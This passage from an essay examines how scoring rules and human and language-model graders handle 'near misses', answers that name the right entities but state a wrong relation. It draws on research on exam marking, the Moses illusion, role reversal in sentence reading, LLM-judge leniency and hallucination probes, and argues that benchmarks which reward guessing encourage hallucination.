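| 0.3 | above 0 |
| 0.5 | anything, even 0 |

When a near miss gets as much credit as "I don't know", there is no reason to abstain unless the answer is certain to be wrong. If a near miss gets 0.5, bluffing scores higher than abstaining even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

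In practice, some wrong answers would be worse than near misses. If those worse answers score 0 and *q* is the chance of a near miss, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* + *qc* > *a*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right and a 60% chance of producing a near miss. If a near miss scores *c* = 0.5 and abstaining scores *a* = 0.3, the model's expected score from answering is 0.4, so it should answer even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

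The formula extends an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that abstaining is never the best choice if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, which is the case where *a* and *c* are both 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined use right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining, which the paper argues encourages models to guess.

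Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. Under their scoring, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" gets 0. Putting *a* = 0 and *c* = −*t*/(1 − *t*) into the formula gives a threshold of exactly *t*. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer has to lose 3 points.

The remaining benchmark, WildBench, has a ten-point scale that may be worse in this respect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that an answer with factual errors can count as "fair" and get 5 or 6, while "I don't know" may count as unhelpful and get 3 or 4. If a judge applies the scale that way, *c* is higher than *a*, and a near miss scores higher than "I don't know".

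AA-Omniscience avoids rewarding guesses as long as the grader classifies answers correctly. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct. But if the grader classes a near miss as "partially correct", it also scores 0. A model whose answer will be either correct or a near miss then does better on average by answering than by abstaining, as long as its chance of being correct is above 0.

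Examiners have long adjusted scores to discourage guessing. Under the negative marking described in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, a wrong choice among *n* options loses 1/(*n* − 1) points and a blank scores 0. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* traces back to 1951 an alternative rule that gives 0 for a wrong choice and 1/*n* for a blank. Whether errors are penalised or blanks rewarded, answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank only when the chance of being right exceeds 1/*n*, which is the chance of picking the right option blindly (20% with five options).

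Someone who knows that vitamin K and warfarin interact, but not in which direction, can also give a vague answer that leaves the direction out. A guess at the direction has about a 50% chance of being right. Under the two-point rubric, guessing scores 0.75 on average and the vague answer scores 0.5. The cap lowers the average for guessing to 0.5, the same as the vague answer. To make the honest vague answer the better choice, the examiner has to give it more than 0.5 or give the near miss less than 0.

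A scoring rule can't change how anyone answers unless they know it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. When the prompt stated no scoring rule and only correct answers earned points, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing 1 point per error, the safeguard raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the stated penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

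That experiment graded answers only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish errors of different sizes. The effect of near-miss credit on guessing follows from the arithmetic, but their experiments don't show how strongly models would respond to such credit.

### Matching the rule to the use

Partial credit is reasonable on a practice quiz, because a teacher can correct the mistake before anyone acts on it and the score helps her see who is close. She should still give the near miss no more credit than the vague answer, and note which relation was wrong. If she only wants to know whether students remember a name, she can ignore a false detail added to it when scoring and correct it in her comments.

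An exam that qualifies people to treat patients needs a cap on the mark, or a penalty, for answers with dangerous errors. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, recommends defining "cardinal errors" in advance. If pharmacy exams did the same, markers would not each have to decide alone how serious it is when an answer swaps the two drugs' roles in an interaction.

In a benchmark that compares models, a near miss should score lower than "I don't know", and the prompt should state both scores. Developers who also want to measure partial knowledge can report the share of near misses separately. Adding that share to the main score would let a model make up for wrong relations with more correct names.

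Answers that people will act on should be graded most strictly, and so should any advice that follows from an error in them. *SoK* recommends judging a candidate's later mistakes against their own earlier decision. Under that rule, a pharmacy student who wrongly thinks vitamin K strengthens warfarin would still get credit for concluding that a patient with a high INR should eat less spinach. This is fair in an exam because the student reasoned correctly from a false belief. If a chatbot gives a patient the same answer, the spinach advice should earn no credit, because it is the part that does the harm.

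## How people grade near misses

A scoring rule can penalise a near miss only if the grader notices the wrong relation. The most direct way to measure how often graders notice would be to give them two versions of an answer, one with a wrong name and one with a wrong relation, and count how many of each they accept. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from examiners' descriptions of their own marking, psychology experiments on how well readers notice errors in sentences, and comparisons of the marks that different people gave the same answers.

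### What examiners look for

Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, asked examiners to think aloud while they marked GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Six experienced examiners marked a mathematics paper and six marked a business studies paper. They first marked three batches of scripts in silence to get used to the paper, then marked up to five more while saying everything that went through their minds. The researchers interviewed them afterwards and sorted what they had said into five strategies:

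- matching: the examiner compares a letter, number or word in a set place with the one in the mark scheme;
- scanning: the examiner searches the whole answer space for a particular detail;
- evaluating: the examiner reads for meaning and judges whether the answer is accurate;
- scrutinising: the examiner didn't expect the answer, and tries to work out what the pupil was thinking and whether it deserves credit;
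- no response: the examiner checks that the space is blank and gives 0.

An examiner who is matching, or scanning for a single word, doesn't have to understand the answer. One business studies examiner, whose expected answer was "Rea Aitkin, chairman", said that "as soon as I see 'Rea Aitkin, chairman', it's two marks". An examiner looking for that whole phrase would probably catch a pupil who called Aitkin the finance director, because the phrase includes the job title. But the examiner could miss a false statement later in the answer, such as one that gave Aitkin somebody else's responsibilities.

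An examiner looked more closely at a less expected name. When a pupil suggested Miss Singh as a decision-maker, the examiner checked who she was, found she was the finance director, and reasoned that finance directors sometimes influence decisions. The examiner then found a reason in the pupil's answer and gave two marks.

These are only two remarks, but they fit Suto and Greatorex's account of scrutinising, which examiners use when an answer is unexpected, wrong or missing from the mark scheme. An examiner who sees a wrong name has a reason to scrutinise the answer immediately, but if the name is right and the role is wrong, the examiner has no such reason until they have read far enough to find the error. The table applies the strategies to the question "Which vitamin counteracts warfarin?", with a mark scheme that gives only "vitamin K".

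| Strategy | "Vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin" | "Vitamin C" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or scanning for the name | full marks on sight | no marks on sight |
| Evaluating | the examiner reads the clause and may notice the error | no marks |
| Scrutinising | unlikely to start, because the name is the expected one | the examiner considers whether vitamin C could be a valid answer |

An examiner who scans answers for a keyword is less likely to accept a wrong one when the question asks how two things are related. If the question is "How does vitamin K affect warfarin?" and the keyword is "counteracts", the examiner won't find it in "vitamin K strengthens warfarin". The examiner could still wrongly accept an answer that says vitamin K "does not counteract" the drug.

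Suto and Greatorex suspected that examiners rely more on quick recognition as they gain experience or confidence. They drew on a theory that divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, and gave the example of chess masters, who can see the strength of a position at a glance. The examiners they interviewed agreed, and several worried that some colleagues switched to quick judgements on particular questions before they were ready. The interviews provide informed opinions but don't measure how anyone's marking changed with practice.

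It is also unclear whether quick strategies make marks less reliable. In *What goes through a marker's mind?*, Greatorex and Suto (2005) counted how often each examiner used each strategy, then compared the examiner's marks on 40 mathematics or 46 business studies scripts with the principal examiner's marks and with the marks from the real exam. Within each subject, they found no clear relationship between an examiner's strategies and the reliability of the marks. Examiners combined strategies on most questions, so someone who scans for a name may well go on to read the rest of the answer.

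That result is only partly reassuring about near misses, because the marks were compared with another examiner's. If both examiners look only for "vitamin K", they will give the near miss the same mark, and their agreement will count as reliable marking.

### Errors that readers miss

People miss errors even when they read for meaning rather than scan. For example, when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even though many of them know that it was Noah who had the ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion" and adds four experiments.

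Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. They warned people that some questions might contain an error that made them unanswerable. People still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing was wrong, despite knowing the relevant facts. In a second study, people judged whether statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", were true or false. They missed the error 26.5% of the time.

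The true-or-false version is closer to grading because a grader also has to decide whether a statement is right. Its results suggest that people can miss about a quarter of such errors even when judging the statement is their only task.

One explanation is that readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember, and accept the sentence if enough of it fits. Reder and Cleeremans proposed this partial-matching account in 1990. The animals, the ark and the number two all fit the story, and Moses is similar enough to Noah for readers to miss the error. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the Moses illusion disappeared.

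A 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit suggests that people often don't notice the error, rather than noticing it and overlooking it to be helpful. The researchers told some people to answer only questions that were literally correct, and others to ignore small errors. If people noticed the errors and then overlooked them, ignoring errors would take an extra step, so the literal task should be easier. But people were slower and made more mistakes on the literal task.

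In the Moses illusion, people accept a question that says Moses, rather than Noah, took two animals of each kind onto the ark. This is the converse of a near miss, because the relation is right and the entity is wrong. If anything, the illusion shows how easily people accept an entity error when the wrong name resembles the right one, so it can't show that people overlook near misses more often than entity errors.

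Partial matching should apply to wrong roles as well as wrong names. "Vitamin K strengthens warfarin" fits what a pharmacist remembers about the interaction between vitamin K and warfarin, except for its direction. People also miss the Moses error more often when the wrong name is closer in meaning to the right one. If the same is true of verbs, "strengthens" should be easier to miss than an unrelated verb, because it and the correct verb, "weakens", both come from the small set of verbs for how one substance affects another.

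The position of the error may matter too. Erickson and Mattson halved the illusion when they both put the wrong name first and asked for a verdict on the statement, so position may not explain the whole effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite later work showing that the illusion depends partly on where a sentence directs the reader's attention. In "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin", the name comes first and the error is in a subordinate clause. A grader should be more likely to miss the error there than in a direct answer to "How does vitamin K affect warfarin?", where the verb is the main point.

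Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments suggest that neither knowledge nor money stops people from treating faulty questions as sound. The researchers gave people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always included an option for questions that couldn't be answered. In one experiment, they later asked for the right name directly, as in "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" People had treated 54% of the faulty questions as sound, and the figure was still 52% when the researchers counted only questions for which people knew the right name.

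In two other experiments, some people won 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. In the first, people without the incentive fell for 9.6 of the 20 faulty questions on average, and people with it fell for 8.1. In the second, the figures were 8.2 and 7.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the two experiments combined, the incentive reduced the illusion slightly but didn't reliably increase the number of correct answers, and people chose "don't know" more often instead.

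Higher stakes therefore seem to have made people more cautious but not much better at finding errors. An exam board that tells its markers to concentrate may get a similarly small improvement. But Speckmann and Unkelbach's volunteers had to rely on memory, so a marker with the correct relation written in front of her has an advantage over them.

### Reversed roles

Experiments on sentences with reversed roles are closer to near misses, because every name is right and the reader has to notice who did what to whom. Cutter, Paterson and Filik, in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, describe a 2003 study by Ferreira that started much of this research. Ferreira played people sentences such as "The man bit the dog" and "The dog was bitten by the man", then asked who did the action or who it was done to.

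| Sentence | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Active, plausible or not | The man bit the dog | about 96% |
| Passive and plausible | The man was bitten by the dog | about 86% |
| Passive and implausible | The dog was bitten by the man | about 72% |

People who misunderstood "The dog was bitten by the man" tended to report that the dog did the biting. Ferreira suggested that listeners use two shortcuts alongside grammar. They assume that the first noun names the one who acts, and that the sentence describes something likely to happen. Both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer for this sentence.

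If graders make the same mistake, they will misread some wrong answers as right. Suppose a student writes that the football club PSG "was acquired by Lionel Messi". A grader who knows that the club acquired Messi, and expects the answer to say so, might read it that way and mark it correct. Graders should misread the active version, "Messi acquired PSG", much less often, since people rarely misreported Ferreira's active sentences.

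Later researchers have questioned whether people misread these sentences. In 2018 Bader and Meng asked people to decide quickly whether each sentence was plausible. Anyone who misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as saying that the dog bit the man should have called it plausible, but people were highly accurate on every type of sentence. Bader and Meng argue that people understand the sentence correctly and make the mistake afterwards, when they have to search their memory of it to answer a question about roles.

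Other tests have produced small effects or none. In 2013, Gibson and colleagues gave people implausible sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball" and asked whether the girl had kicked something. People misinterpreted passives more often than actives, but only by 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points across three experiments.

Cutter and colleagues had 60 younger and 60 older adults read that a peasant had executed a king, in active-style or passive wording. The next sentence said that either the peasant or the king then rode home. Readers who had misunderstood the passive should have found it less odd that the king rode home. Reading times showed no sign of this in either age group.

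Researchers still disagree about whether readers misinterpret noncanonical sentences. Burnsky and Staub answered Bader and Meng with two experiments in which people completed unfinished sentences, and concluded that readers do misinterpret them (*Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*). Christianson, Deshaies and colleagues note that readers also do worse on implausible sentences with reversed word order when they have to verify a paraphrase (*Did I read that right?*, 2021).

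How well people catch reversed roles may therefore depend on how they grade. A grader who reads a short statement and decides whether it is true is doing a task like Bader and Meng's, and will probably do well. Checking whether an answer means the same as a reference is more like verifying a paraphrase. The riskiest method may be to read a long answer, turn to the mark scheme and try to remember which role the student gave to each thing, because that relies on memory, as Ferreira's task did. Graders can easily guard against this by looking back at the student's words before giving the mark.

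All these experiments used facts that everyone knows, so they don't show how graders behave when they don't already know the direction of an effect.

### How closely graders agree

Studies of real marking show closer agreement, at least on short answers. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) compared examiners' marks from 38 public exams with the marks their team leaders gave the same answers. The two marks were identical about 99% of the time on the typical one-mark question, and less often on questions worth more marks. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013), which used data from the exam board OCR, reports the same pattern and finds that more markers strayed outside the accepted margin on long papers than on short ones.

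*Determinants of grader agreement* (Padó and Padó, 2021) analysed six collections of short answers that two people had graded. The graders agreed on 96% of the answers to questions from the US immigration quiz. They agreed on 77% of the much longer answers from a German university programming class, even though scores counted as agreeing if they differed by less than half the available points.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach's project, three coders judged each reply to the open questions about names such as Noah's, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.95).

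But high agreement doesn't show that graders catch near misses. If 3% of the answers were near misses, two graders could disagree on every one and still agree on 97% of the answers. They could also both accept every near miss, which wouldn't lower their agreement. Neither Bramley nor Padó and Padó separated wrong names from wrong relations, so their figures can't rule out either possibility.

Padó and Padó found that graders agree less about wrong answers than about right ones. For factual recall questions in subjects such as science, the odds that two graders agreed were about three times as high when the answer was correct. For questions that test understanding, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high. Padó and Padó attribute the lower agreement on wrong answers to graders usually having a correct answer to compare with but no similar set of wrong answers. Near misses may be especially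 hard to judge this way because they partly match the correct answer.

Some graders are too severe. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) describes research by Weigle on people marking English learners' writing. Inexperienced markers were harsher than experienced ones until training removed the difference. Harsh markers presumably accept fewer near misses but also reject more correct answers.

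Careful graders can catch near misses, as the investigators in Shiferaw and colleagues' study did with the wrong warfarin dose. But they had only 36 responses to check, and an examiner with hundreds of scripts has less time for each.

Good writing may also influence how graders judge content, which psychologists call a halo effect. Padó and Padó cite a 2019 study by Weiss and colleagues, which found that language errors had a disproportionate effect on teachers' grades for written final exams in German. The study shows that poor language lowers grades, so it is only weak evidence that fluent language makes graders overlook a wrong relation.

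### Disagreement over partly correct answers

Graders may agree on what is wrong with an answer but disagree about how much credit it deserves. Padó and Padó describe a question that asked language learners for three requirements from a German job advertisement. One learner gave only two. The graders had to give full marks or none. The first accepted the answer because both requirements were correct, and the second rejected it because one was missing.

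A wider scale doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners mark the same answers to a practice version of the Thai bar exam. Each question was worth 10 points, and each examiner had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. The examiners gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8.

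The question was about when a company is bound by what its directors do. The candidate reached the right conclusion but relied on a general rule and never cited the decisive section, which protects outsiders who act in good faith. All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was right and the citation was missing. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but they don't specify which range applies when a decisive section is missing. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable, and the other two considered it good.

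The same examiner also gave two other answers with this fault a 1 and a 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 7. This examiner wasn't much harsher on the remaining 12 answers that all three marked, averaging 5.5 compared with about 6.3 and 6.1 for the others.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was −0.34 for the five answers to this question and 0.75 for the ten answers to the other two. The examiners hadn't practised together beforehand, and doing so might have exposed the problem.

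The candidate's fault was an omission, so the answer wasn't a near miss. It is closer to the vague answer "vitamin K and warfarin interact". But if a candidate cited the right section and misstated its effect, the examiners would similarly have to decide how much a correct conclusion is worth without a sound reason. I expect they would split again unless the rules already settled this.

### What helps human graders

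The most obvious remedy is for the mark scheme to give the relation as well as the name, as in the procedure for annotators. Suto and Greatorex suggest listing the key information that examiners can scan for, because this makes marking more efficient. Where the role matters, the list should include the relation.

A mark scheme can also list wrong relations. Bramley reproduces one for a chemistry question about how carbon monoxide poisons people. The gas attaches to the iron in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which stops oxygen from reaching the body. The scheme gives a mark for this attachment and adds "NOT redox", which rules out answers claiming that the iron gains or loses electrons. Such an answer is a near miss because it names the right substances but the wrong reaction between them.

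Listing wrong answers in a mark scheme may make marking less consistent. Bramley found that markers agreed less when the scheme for a short question included a wrong answer, both for questions with a single fixed answer and for more open questions worth one or two marks. One possible reason is that an examiner who is matching words sees the student's answer in the scheme and gives it a mark without noticing that the scheme lists it as wrong.

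Exam boards may also list wrong answers mainly for questions that are already hard to mark. Bramley's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and only 20 of the roughly 330 one-mark questions had mark schemes listing a wrong answer. Bramley calls for experiments that change one feature of a mark scheme at a time. Until someone runs them, it seems sensible to list the most likely wrong relations but keep them well apart from the accepted answers.

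*Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment* (Pollitt, 2008) describes a method for predicting the answers that a particular group of candidates might give to a question. Examiners can use it to find weaknesses in the question or gaps in the mark scheme before anyone sits the exam. For a question about a relation, the question writer could start predicting near misses by reversing the direction, swapping the roles and replacing a cause with a correlation.

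An examiner can make the relation harder to overlook by asking about it separately. For example, "Which vitamin affects warfarin, and how?" could be split into two parts, one asking for the vitamin and the other asking whether it makes the drug stronger or weaker. The direction would then be a one-word answer with its own mark. Among one-mark questions, Bramley found average agreement of 99.4% on those with a single fixed answer and 96.7% on those that allowed more varied wording.

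Splitting the question invites students to guess the direction, and it no longer tests whether they would think to mention it. Bramley points out more generally that changing a question to improve agreement between graders can also change what it assesses.

Training can also address near misses. In England, examiners usually meet before marking begins to go through the mark scheme, practise on real answers and discuss them. A senior examiner then checks a sample of each person's marking. Suto and colleagues report that after such a meeting, inexperienced graduates marked mathematics and physics almost as accurately as experienced examiners. Both groups were more accurate on questions that needed only matching or simple scanning than on those that required more thought.

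It is less clear which kind of training works best. Suto and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced biology examiners received different combinations of a meeting, personal feedback and written notes from the lead examiner. No combination was significantly better than the others when the researchers compared total marks. Totals could easily hide an improvement in grading the few answers that contain a wrong relation. A better test would include near misses among the practice answers and count how many each examiner accepts.

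Some of the examiners Suto and Greatorex interviewed thought that knowing about the five strategies would help markers check themselves, by reminding them to evaluate some answers instead of scanning them. A more concrete check would be for markers to write down the relation the student gave, such as "K strengthens", before looking at the mark scheme, so that they at least read the verb. This takes a few seconds and may not be worth doing for every question.

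## How language-model judges grade near misses

A model judge doesn't get tired or stop reading after the right name, which are two reasons a human marker might miss a wrong verb. But it could still be worse at detecting wrong verbs than wrong names, or it could detect a wrong verb and give credit anyway.

The Halluverse-M3 test is still the most direct comparison of the two kinds of error. Abdaljalil and colleagues asked 14 models to name the type of error in a falsified text. The table gives the accuracy of the strongest and weakest models on English texts.

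| Model and text | Entity errors | Relation errors | Sentence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 96.1% | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-7B, answers | 77.5% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 90.1% | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 69.8% | 58.4% | 45.1% |

Every model did worse on relation errors than on entity errors, in all four languages and on both kinds of text. The gap was always between 9 and 14 percentage points and hardly depended on how capable the model was.

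These results don't show that judges overlook wrong relations. The models could see the original and knew that the copy contained an error, so they had no chance to accept a wrong answer. A model that picked "entity" whenever it was unsure would also score well on entity errors and badly on the other two types, even if it noticed all three equally often. The accuracy figures don't rule this out because they don't show which wrong labels the models picked.

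The relation scores also cover wrong dates and quantities. GPT-4o made the falsified copies, which Abdaljalil and colleagues say may have helped it recognise the errors. That could explain why it came first, but not why the other 13 models show the same gap.

The newest models in the test, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But I wouldn't assume they have closed the gap, since it was about as wide for strong models as for weak ones.

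### Accepting and rejecting answers

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models decide whether an answer is right, which Halluverse-M3 does not test. The judges read trivia questions, reference answers and the responses of nine models, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The task was easy for people, as three human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

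The researchers then sorted the errors in 900 responses from a small Llama model by type and counted how many wrong responses of each type two of the best judges had rejected. Their example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Error | Example | Rejected by GPT-4 | Rejected by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I instead of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
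| Too many entities | James I added to the list | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | a list of only four monarchs | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Both judges caught nearly all the wrong names, but GPT-4 accepted about two thirds of the under-specified responses and Llama-3 70B accepted more than three quarters.

The scheme has no category for wrong relations, so its results are only indirect evidence about near misses. Like an under-specified answer, a near miss contains no wrong names, but it states a false relation, which a judge can catch if the reference answer gives the correct one. The results do show that a judge can be strict about one kind of error and very lenient about another.

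Thakur and colleagues also tested a program that accepts any response containing the reference answer. It would accept "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin", yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Near misses were probably either rare in these trivia responses or about equally common across the nine models. A grader can therefore rank models correctly without detecting any near misses.

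### Measuring leniency

Thakur and colleagues describe each judge's leniency with two probabilities. Pc is the probability that the judge applies the criteria properly and so gives the correct verdict. When it doesn't apply them properly, it calls the answer correct with probability P+, whatever the answer says. A judge that leaned neither way would have a P+ of 0.5.

A judge therefore accepts a wrong answer with probability

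(1 − Pc) × P+

and rejects a right one with probability

(1 − Pc) × (1 − P+).

GPT-4 accepts about 9% of wrong answers, calculated as (1 − Pc) × P+, where Pc is 0.87 and P+ is 0.69. The table compares GPT-4 with two other judges.

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 33.7% | 0.3% |
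| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM-7B, a small model built for judging, fail to apply the criteria about equally often. When they fail, Llama-2 70B says "correct" almost every time, while JudgeLM-7B usually says "incorrect". For most of the judges, the probability of saying "correct" in such cases (P+) was well above 0.5.

The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to catch, but Thakur and colleagues' own error counts show that they aren't. It gives GPT-4 a 9% chance of accepting any wrong answer, but in the 900 responses GPT-4 accepted 1.7% of those with a wrong entity and 66.1% of the under-specified ones. A judge's leniency is an average over the errors in the sample, so a judge with a low false acceptance rate can still often accept near misses. High agreement between human graders can hide the same problem.

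Thakur and colleagues also report that the best judges made more false rejections than false acceptances. A lenient judge can do this if most of the answers it grades are right. Under their formula, false rejections outnumber false acceptances only when the share of right answers is higher than P+. That threshold is 69% for GPT-4 and 90% for Llama-3 70B, and 90% seems high for a test taken mostly by small models. The formula may be too crude to fit both judges.

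These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since a current judge is unlikely to accept a third of all wrong trivia answers. Llama-2 70B also accepted many responses that were only "Yes" or "Sure".

### Undeserved partial credit

A judge that can give intermediate scores can mark an answer down for an error and still score it too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on rating how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3. The models scored 45% to 67% of the passages higher than human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the inflation was mild. The models often rated irrelevant passages as somewhat relevant but rarely gave them the top score.

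A near miss might get partial credit in the same way, because it is about the right subject. But a passage can be relevant without being true, so a relevance judge could fairly give a high score to one that falsely claims vitamin K strengthens warfarin, if the search was about the two. The models in Yu and colleagues' study are also small by current standards, at 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Larger models have trouble with partly correct answers too. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used two biology questions that ask for a chain of causes, one about how carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and the other about anaemia. An expert marked 152 high-school students' answers to each question against ten yes-or-no criteria. The researchers counted how many of the ten criteria each of the other graders marked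 differently from the expert.

| Grader | Smoking: 0 criteria met | Smoking: 6 met | Smoking: 10 met | Anaemia: 0 met | Anaemia: 6 met | Anaemia: 10 met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Small model trained on 669 students' answers | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.96 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 4.06 | 2.18 |

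On answers that met six of the ten criteria, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the expert on almost three criteria, while the second human expert disagreed on half a criterion or less. GPT-5.2 was also no closer to the expert overall than the older GPT-4o when both had ten marked examples per criterion. This result is a reason to test OpenAI's newer models rather than assume they grade partly correct answers better.

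The counts show whether a grader was too generous or too harsh only at the two ends of the scale. Every disagreement is undeserved credit when an answer meets none of the ten criteria, and wrongly withheld credit when it meets all of them. GPT-5.2 credited the worst answers with about one criterion each and withheld almost no credit from the best, so it leaned slightly towards leniency.

Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse on the anaemia question. It credited answers that met none of the ten criteria with more than five, and answers that met all ten with only about eight. I wouldn't read much into this, because there were few answers at each level and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used prompts written for GPT-4o.

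Most importantly for near misses, the study doesn't separate half-right answers that leave out a step from those that reverse one.

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) used the open model Gemma-3-27B to grade other models' answers to Greek school exams. One question asked which word in an ancient text a pronoun refers to. The answer made an entity error by naming the wrong word, but it also said something about the wider passage. The judge identified the mistake and still gave 0.25 out of 1, on the grounds that the answer showed some understanding of the passage.

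Another example is closer to a near miss. In a language question, models had to give a synonym of "change" in a sentence saying that a venue's opening hours may change without notice. One model used a Greek verb that means moving from one place to another. It kept the rest of the sentence and got only the verb wrong, and the judge gave it 0.50.

The other example is a maths problem about two children who have 27 sweets between them. After one gives some to the other, they have 15 and 12. The question asked how many each had at the start, which was 21 and 6, but the model answered with the later amounts, 15 and 12. The judge gave no credit, but its explanation wrongly stated that 15 and 12 met none of the problem's conditions. They add up to 27 and differ by the required three.

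Kyriazi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often judges grade this way. They show that the same judge can catch a wrong role in one answer and give half marks to another answer that has a wrong verb.

### Tools that look for false names

Developers also use specialised tools to find false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained small classifiers called probes to read a model's internal activity as it writes and flag false names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe caught 72% of the false entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones.

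The probe may fail to detect near misses because of the labels used to train it. For each answer, another model searched the web and marked every entity as supported or unsupported. In "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin", both entities are real and belong in a correct answer, but the verb is wrong. A scheme that labels only entities cannot record that error. Obeso and colleagues name this as the main limit of their approach.

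The labelling was looser in practice. The labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", when it couldn't attribute the error to one name. The probes could also distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems, which contain no entities of this kind. They may therefore catch some relation errors, but they would need to be tested on near misses before anyone relied on them for this.

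Using such a tool as a filter could also change the mix of errors that remain. Suppose a set of answers contains 90 entity errors and 10 relation errors, and the filter removes 70% of the entity errors but no relation errors. That leaves 27 entity errors and 10 relation errors, so the share of relation errors rises from 10% to 27%. A judge that is weak at detecting relation errors would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

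### Judges that are too strict

Other judges are too strict, including JudgeLM-7B and Zhao and Li's strictest judge, which rejected half of the correct science answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 was too lenient with short answers in Finnish and in physics, and another in which models graded more harshly or more leniently than people, depending on the medical course.

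The most recent study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are fast, cheap models of the kind developers often use as judges. It also tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Seven of the study's nine human-rated datasets used ordered scales for qualities such as grammar or helpfulness. On six of those seven, all four judges' average scores were lower than people's.

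The difference was largest for essays by English learners. Human graders put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Not every model was this harsh on the essays. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was much closer to the human ratings.

These results show that language models are not always generous graders, but a harsh judge isn't necessarily good at catching near misses. It may mark every essay down a level and still fail to detect that one of them reverses a cause and its effect.

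### Different judges, same mistakes

A second judge can catch near misses that the first one accepts, but it helps less when the two make the same mistakes. If each judge accepts 10% of near misses and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If the second judge repeats nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes, both accept 9%.

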